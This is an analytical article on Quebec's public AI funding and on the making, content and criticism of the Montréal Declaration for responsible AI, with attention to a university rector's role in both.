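In a study, Maxime Colleret, then a doctoral student at UQAM, and Yves Gingras, then a history professor there, argued that Quebec had assembled its AI policy quickly, relying on a familiar "rhetoric of 'technological gap'" and naively accepting promises that the province could lead the world. Advisers warn that Quebec is falling behind, and a government that ignores them looks timid. If it spends the money and the promised revolution doesn't arrive, voters will probably have forgotten by then. The study compares AI with biotechnology in the 1980s and nanotechnology in the 2000s, when Quebec heard similar promises. Colleret and Gingras thought that a province producing about 1% of the world's scientific publications should make sure it can use the other 99%, rather than stake so much on one field.

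They counted at least C$960.3 million in public funding announced since 2016. In 2019, Quebec gave Mila, IVADO, IVADO Labs and Scale AI just over C$80 million, about C$20 million more than the entire budget of the provincial fund for natural sciences and engineering. That comparison is more informative than the total, which includes C$230 million in federal money for Scale AI, a consortium with members in Ontario, and C$99 million that the Caisse invested in Element AI. They also credited Mila with the whole C$100 million promised in 2017, although the committee had recommended C$80 million for it.

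They also complained that the advisers were recommending money for their own organizations, and they named both co-chairs. Breton's university stood to gain from an investment in Mila, and they thought it logical that he would promote a centre attached to it while overlooking nearly every other university in Quebec. They added that none of this broke the law.

The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the government than to Breton. Rectors are supposed to seek money for their universities. The government chose a rector to co-chair the committee, gave IVADO's founders most of the academic seats, and then asked it where to invest. Some of the ties were looser at the start than they look in the study. Colleret and Gingras counted three people from the venture-capital firm on the committee, but in 2017 the government had listed only one of them under that firm. UQAM had no seat, so its professors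 were not entirely disinterested either.

Mila gave the fullest account of what the money had produced in a brief of May 2021. It said that its research community had grown from 230 to 573 people in three years and was the largest group of academic machine-learning researchers in the world. Its federally funded research chairs had risen from 12 to 48 and its industrial partners from 19 to 60. Its researchers had published 1,889 articles since 2018, more than a third of them with industry co-authors, and it had completed 112 applied projects, mostly with Quebec companies.

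Mila wrote the brief to ask for more money. Among other things, it wanted faster computing, because it had about 1.5 graphics processors per researcher and was aiming for four. Colleret and Gingras had predicted that well-funded AI organizations would say they needed still more money to keep their "leadership", and Mila's argument was close to that. Mila's count of the people working there could still be accurate. The figures are good evidence that Quebec had become a major centre of AI research, but weaker evidence that the public got value for its money, because they measure activity and because Mila acknowledged in the same brief that Quebec organizations were slow to adopt AI.

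The financial record partly supported the critics. In the year to March 2019, Mila received about C$14.5 million from governments but only C$458,000 in sponsorships and research contracts. The American company ServiceNow bought Element AI in November 2020 for $230 million, little more than a year after investors had valued it at over $600 million. Scale AI's *Portrait de l’IA d’ici 2023* (2023) reported that foreign companies owned nearly half the patents in the field. Scale AI is publicly funded and promotes Canadian AI, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the foreign share.

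AI has since advanced much faster than Colleret and Gingras expected. They were wrong to predict that the excitement would fade and that AI would become a useful tool that fell well short of its promoters' predictions. But their doubts about Quebec don't depend on that forecast, because AI can transform the world economy while most of the profit from research done in Montreal goes elsewhere.

### The institutions after Breton

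Under Breton's successor, Daniel Jutras, IVADO won a second grant from the same federal fund. In June 2023 the Government of Canada (2023) announced more than C$124 million for R3AI, a project to develop "robust, reasoning, and responsible" AI for uses such as drug discovery, health care and climate policy. The award was about a third larger in nominal terms than the 2016 grant. Polytechnique Montréal noted that IVADO by then also included McGill and Université Laval.

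Université Laval, which had no seat on the steering committee, also got its own AI institute. The province granted it C$3.09 million over three years in January 2020 (Université Laval, *Un élan pour l’intelligence artificielle à Québec*, 2020), and the university announced further provincial support in April 2026 (Université Laval, 2026). Quebec also kept funding the Montreal organizations. *Décret 274-2023* (Gouvernement du Québec, 2023) authorized up to C$24 million for IVADO Labs over four budget years, and the province gave IVADO C$8 million to last until 2026 (CNW, *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2024). IVADO named a new director of research support in January 2026 (IVADO, 2026).

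In September 2025, Larochelle became scientific director of Mila, a post Bengio had long held. St. Albert Gazette's *Quebec AI institute Mila names Hugo Larochelle as scientific director* described him as the former head of Google's AI laboratory in Montreal, whose opening the province had celebrated when it launched Breton's committee. An AI chair, now at Mila, still carried Ubisoft's name. According to Sandusky (2025), in *Derek Nowrouzezahrai*, its holder was working to make video game physics more realistic.

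## The Montréal Declaration and Breton's statements on responsible AI

Less than six months after Quebec made Breton co-chair of the committee planning its AI industry, his university began work on an ethical code for AI. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists wrote the code, which UdeM sponsored and published as the Montréal Declaration on 4 December 2018. Breton spoke in its favour that day as rector, but there is no evidence that he had any further role.

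### The forum of November 2017

Two UdeM professors, the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac and the design scholar Christophe Abrassart, directed the project. In *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018), they traced the problem to the 1950s, when decision algorithms came into use in health care to sort emergency patients or predict heart attacks. People already had to ask whether a human would make the final decision and who would answer for a mistake. Learning algorithms made these questions more pressing, because a single system could now recognize a face, assess the person's behaviour and decide what to do. They thought no fixed ranking of values could resolve the resulting conflicts, such as the one between public safety and individual liberty.

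The Montreal organizers acknowledged that others had already drawn up principles for AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a three-day conference that produced the 23 Asilomar principles. Bengio took part in the conference, and more than 1,200 researchers signed the principles. The Montreal organizers wanted to consult the public as well.

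The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research-funding agencies, had joined UdeM in planning an international forum on AI's effects on society. UdeM's organizing committee proposed launching a declaration there. The forum took place on 2 and 3 November at the Palais des congrès, Montreal's convention centre. Its topics included cybersecurity, legal responsibility, health care and smart cities, according to Ville de Montréal's *Forum AI responsible* (2017).

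At the end of the forum, the organizers presented a preliminary version built on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Dilhac and Abrassart described it as deliberately simple and uncontroversial, so that the public could interpret and complete it.

### The public consultation

The workshops began in February 2018. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, discussed fictional situations set in 2025. They identified the ethical problems in each situation, then proposed ways to address them.

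In one story, Soline, an elderly woman with dementia, can stay at home because a robot called Vigilo prepares her pills and talks with her, and her family can check every interaction. Participants asked whether the family and medical staff would still be responsible for her care, and whether Soline would want her relatives to know everything about her. Among other things, the group proposed that research programmes support open-source algorithms, which might make the robot cheaper and easier to inspect but would not resolve either question.

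The university counted 15 workshops over three months, with more than 500 participants. Dilhac later told a House of Commons committee that there had been more than 20 public events over eight months, including some in Paris and Brussels, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. His total probably includes the autumn activities. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists one of these, a retreat on 17 October where about 50 union officials and employees discussed AI and work. People could also fill in an online questionnaire or submit a brief.

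The 500 participants were too few to represent Quebec, but enough to find gaps in the draft. They most often prioritized responsibility, followed by autonomy and privacy. They also raised concerns about reliability and the environment, and the final text has separate principles on prudence and sustainable development. The drafters split justice into equity and diversity, and added solidarity. They removed knowledge as a separate value but kept digital literacy under autonomy. Participants at every table agreed on the need for legislation, training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI.

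### The ten principles

Sources give two locations for the release of the final version. CIRANO, a Montreal research centre and a partner in the project, recorded an official launch at the Caisse de dépôt on the morning of the release. Bengio's account in The Conversation, *The Montréal Declaration*, describes a signing attended by about 500 people at the Society for Arts and Technology. These may have been two events on the same day, or the sources may disagree.

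Under the Montréal Declaration (2018), AI must increase the well-being of all sentient beings, respect people's autonomy and privacy, and preserve the bonds between people and between generations. It must be intelligible and open to democratic control, contribute to a just society, and leave room for different ways of life. Developers must anticipate harm, humans must remain responsible for decisions, and AI must be environmentally sustainable.

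The principles have no fixed order of importance. Dilhac gave MPs the example of medical data, where privacy may carry less weight if using the data improves patients' health and the patients consent. The ten principles contain 62 more specific rules. The team also made policy recommendations, including an independent organization to study AI's social effects and a policy on audits and certification.

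The ninth principle, responsibility, has five rules, and the story of Soline is a good test of them. Suppose Vigilo gives her the wrong pills.

1. Only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI's recommendations. Her family therefore cannot simply blame the robot.
2. A human must take the final decision on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit. A doctor or nurse would have to approve a change in her medication, though presumably not every pill. The French version has no exception for time or circumstances, but it uses the weaker "devrait" (should).
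3. Only humans may decide to kill. This rule is meant for other cases.
4. People who authorize an AI to commit an offence, or negligently let it do so, are responsible for the offence.
5. If the AI is proven reliable and people used it as intended, it is not reasonable to blame those who developed or used it.

Under the first and last rules together, nobody would be to blame if Vigilo had a good record and everyone had used it properly. That may be fair, as with a rare side effect of a well-tested drug, but Soline might still need compensation, and the principle has no rule for compensation.

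The definition of "reliable" also matters. In its French glossary, Déclaration de Montréal (2018) defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, though hardly anyone would accept the lower figure for a device such as a pill dispenser. The eighth principle, prudence, partly addresses this problem. It requires AI systems to meet strict reliability standards before they go on the market and public authorities to have access to the tests, but it sets no minimum score.

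### Who did the work

The published credits differ from one stage to the next.

| Work | People credited |
|---|---|
| Forum, November 2017 | A ten-member scientific committee, including Bengio, Dilhac and two UdeM vice-rectors, Louise Béliveau (student and academic affairs) and Marie-Josée Hébert (research) |
| Preliminary version, November 2017 | Nine drafters, including Bengio, Dilhac, the McGill computer scientist Joëlle Pineau and the University of Michigan philosopher Peter Railton |
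| Declaration, December 2018 | A team of 18, mostly professors, from several universities |
| Full report, December 2018 | Dilhac, Abrassart and Nathalie Voarino, a doctoral student in bioethics |

Université de Montréal names Dilhac as the leader of the committee that developed the Declaration. The management team had four members: Voarino; Isabelle Bayard and Anne-Marie Savoie, who worked in Hébert's vice-rectorate; and Joliane Grandmont-Benoit, who worked in Béliveau's. Savoie and Grandmont-Benoit are also listed as contributors to the *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2018).

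Breton's name is not on any of these lists. Since two of his vice-rectors helped organize the forum and their staff helped manage the project, he must at least have allowed it to go ahead. He may have done more in private, for instance by finding money or persuading partners to join, but no known document credits him with the idea, the drafting or the negotiations.

### What Breton said about responsible AI

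When Quebec's AI committee was launched in May 2017, CNW published an enthusiastic statement by Breton that did not mention risks or ethics. A year later the committee proposed an international centre of expertise on responsible AI. Breton was co-chair, so he presumably supported the proposal, but it came from 12 people, and it is not known who suggested it.

His fullest known statement on the subject is two sentences in UdeM's press release of 4 December 2018, *Developing AI in a responsible way*. He recalled the university's part in many AI breakthroughs and said he was pleased that researchers and leaders from science, law, business and politics had come together around AI's "social and ethical challenges". He then invited everyone interested in the subject to read and sign the Declaration "so that their voice can be heard".

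By saying this, Breton accepted that AI raises social and ethical problems and that computer scientists should not deal with them alone. He also endorsed the Declaration, at least in general terms, but he did not name a particular danger, call for a law or promise that UdeM would apply the principles to its own research and administration. His invitation was a little odd, because people who sign a finished text are supporting what others have written, and their chance to be heard had been during the workshops.

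In the same release, Bengio spoke more personally, saying that he felt a great responsibility to see that the results of his research benefited as many people as possible. During the 2014 debate on religious symbols, Breton had said specifically what he would do if the government asked him to dismiss a professor. But there is no known speech, interview, opinion piece or foreword in which he set out his views on how governments or companies should control AI. The Declaration cannot be taken as a statement of his views, since he did not write it or comment on any of its principles.

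### Criticism of the Declaration's purpose

Objections began during the consultation. Dilhac and Abrassart reported that people had asked what a declaration could change, whether it was a rather vain academic exercise, and whether the world already had too many manifestos on AI ethics. Some asked whether setting ethical limits on AI amounted to endorsing it. Others doubted that public institutions were able or willing to regulate such a profitable technology.

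The two directors replied that nobody should dismiss these objections, because past technologies had given people good reason for distrust. But they asked critics not to undermine every effort to steer AI in a better direction. Deploring AI's effects, they wrote, would neither stop innovation nor change its course. That is a weak answer to the first objection. If criticism cannot change the course of innovation, it is hard to see why a voluntary declaration would.

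In his master's thesis, *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires*, Senneville-Robert (2021) compared AI research in Montreal and Toronto, using twelve interviews and a press review. He discussed the Declaration in a chapter on efforts to legitimize AI research, under the heading "complexe montréalais de l'IA éthique" (the Montreal ethical-AI complex). He concluded that structural conditions explained why representatives of Montreal's AI sector identified more strongly with "ethical and responsible" development than Toronto's did, an explanation that does not imply anyone was insincere.

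The organizers' own statements give it some support. Dilhac told MPs that AI could not be deployed without public trust, and that only a participatory process could sustain that trust. He meant that the public should have good reasons to trust the people involved, but a company with AI to sell would also find such a process useful. In a passage that reads like promotion, Dilhac and Abrassart's report also praised Montreal's laboratories and start-ups and claimed that the city's AI community fully accepted its ethical responsibilities.

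Industry was also closer to the drafting than Dilhac's testimony might suggest. He told the MPs that companies must stop wanting to write the ethical principles in place of citizens and experts. But Pineau, a McGill professor who helped draft both versions, also ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal, and Bengio had co-founded Element AI.

The team's account of what citizens wanted also became milder. Déclaration de Montréal (2018), the interim report of June 2018, said that the great majority of participants wanted to prevent monopolies, or even to limit companies' influence through more coercive and legal measures. The December version kept the limits on large companies but dropped the coercive measures. The June report also said that most participants wanted humans to make the final decision whatever the application, which the December version narrowed to cases where fundamental interests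 were at stake. This second change may only have made the demand more practical, and the team still listed legislation among the participants' priorities.

The Declaration's content is the best evidence against the view that it was mainly advertising. Its rules would prevent AI services from becoming monopolies, recognize people's online activity as labour that creates value, and require companies to open their code to public authorities. The Declaration probably did help Montreal's reputation, but somebody whose only aim was to attract Google and Microsoft would have left these rules out.

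The Montréal Declaration's main weakness is that it is not binding, so a company can sign it and change nothing. Dilhac pointed out to MPs that the Declaration of Helsinki, on the ethics of medical research, is not binding either, and said that his group was working to turn the Montréal principles into industrial standards. Helsinki became influential because research ethics boards and medical journals insisted on it, and the Montréal Declaration would need similar backing.

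### Use since 2018

In UdeM's press release of 4 December 2018, Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, said a new international observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology would "most certainly" be based on the Declaration's principles. An earlier workshop to plan the observatory was a follow-up to the 2017 forum, according to CNW's *Le Québec jette les bases d'un observatoire mondial*.

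The Declaration is available in ten languages and remains open for signature on its website. The project team published a report in December 2022 on the project's first four years. In 2023 UdeM and Mila announced a summer school on responsible AI and human rights, and the Montreal theatre company Duceppe was developing a play on the subject with the playwright Dominique Leclerc. The Declaration also has a small funding programme, which supported two projects led by UdeM researchers in March 2023. That December, the team announced C$13,276 for a project to improve access to AI for people with disabilities.

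The news page of the Montréal Declaration also lists "initiatives linked to the Declaration". They include an international consultation that UNESCO launched in 2020, with about 50 deliberative activities, and a 2021 report on AI in finance by the Autorité des marchés financiers, Quebec's financial regulator. The most recent is a March 2024 paper on universities' role in AI by the U7+ alliance of universities. The page does not show that UNESCO or the regulator adopted any of the Declaration's ten principles.
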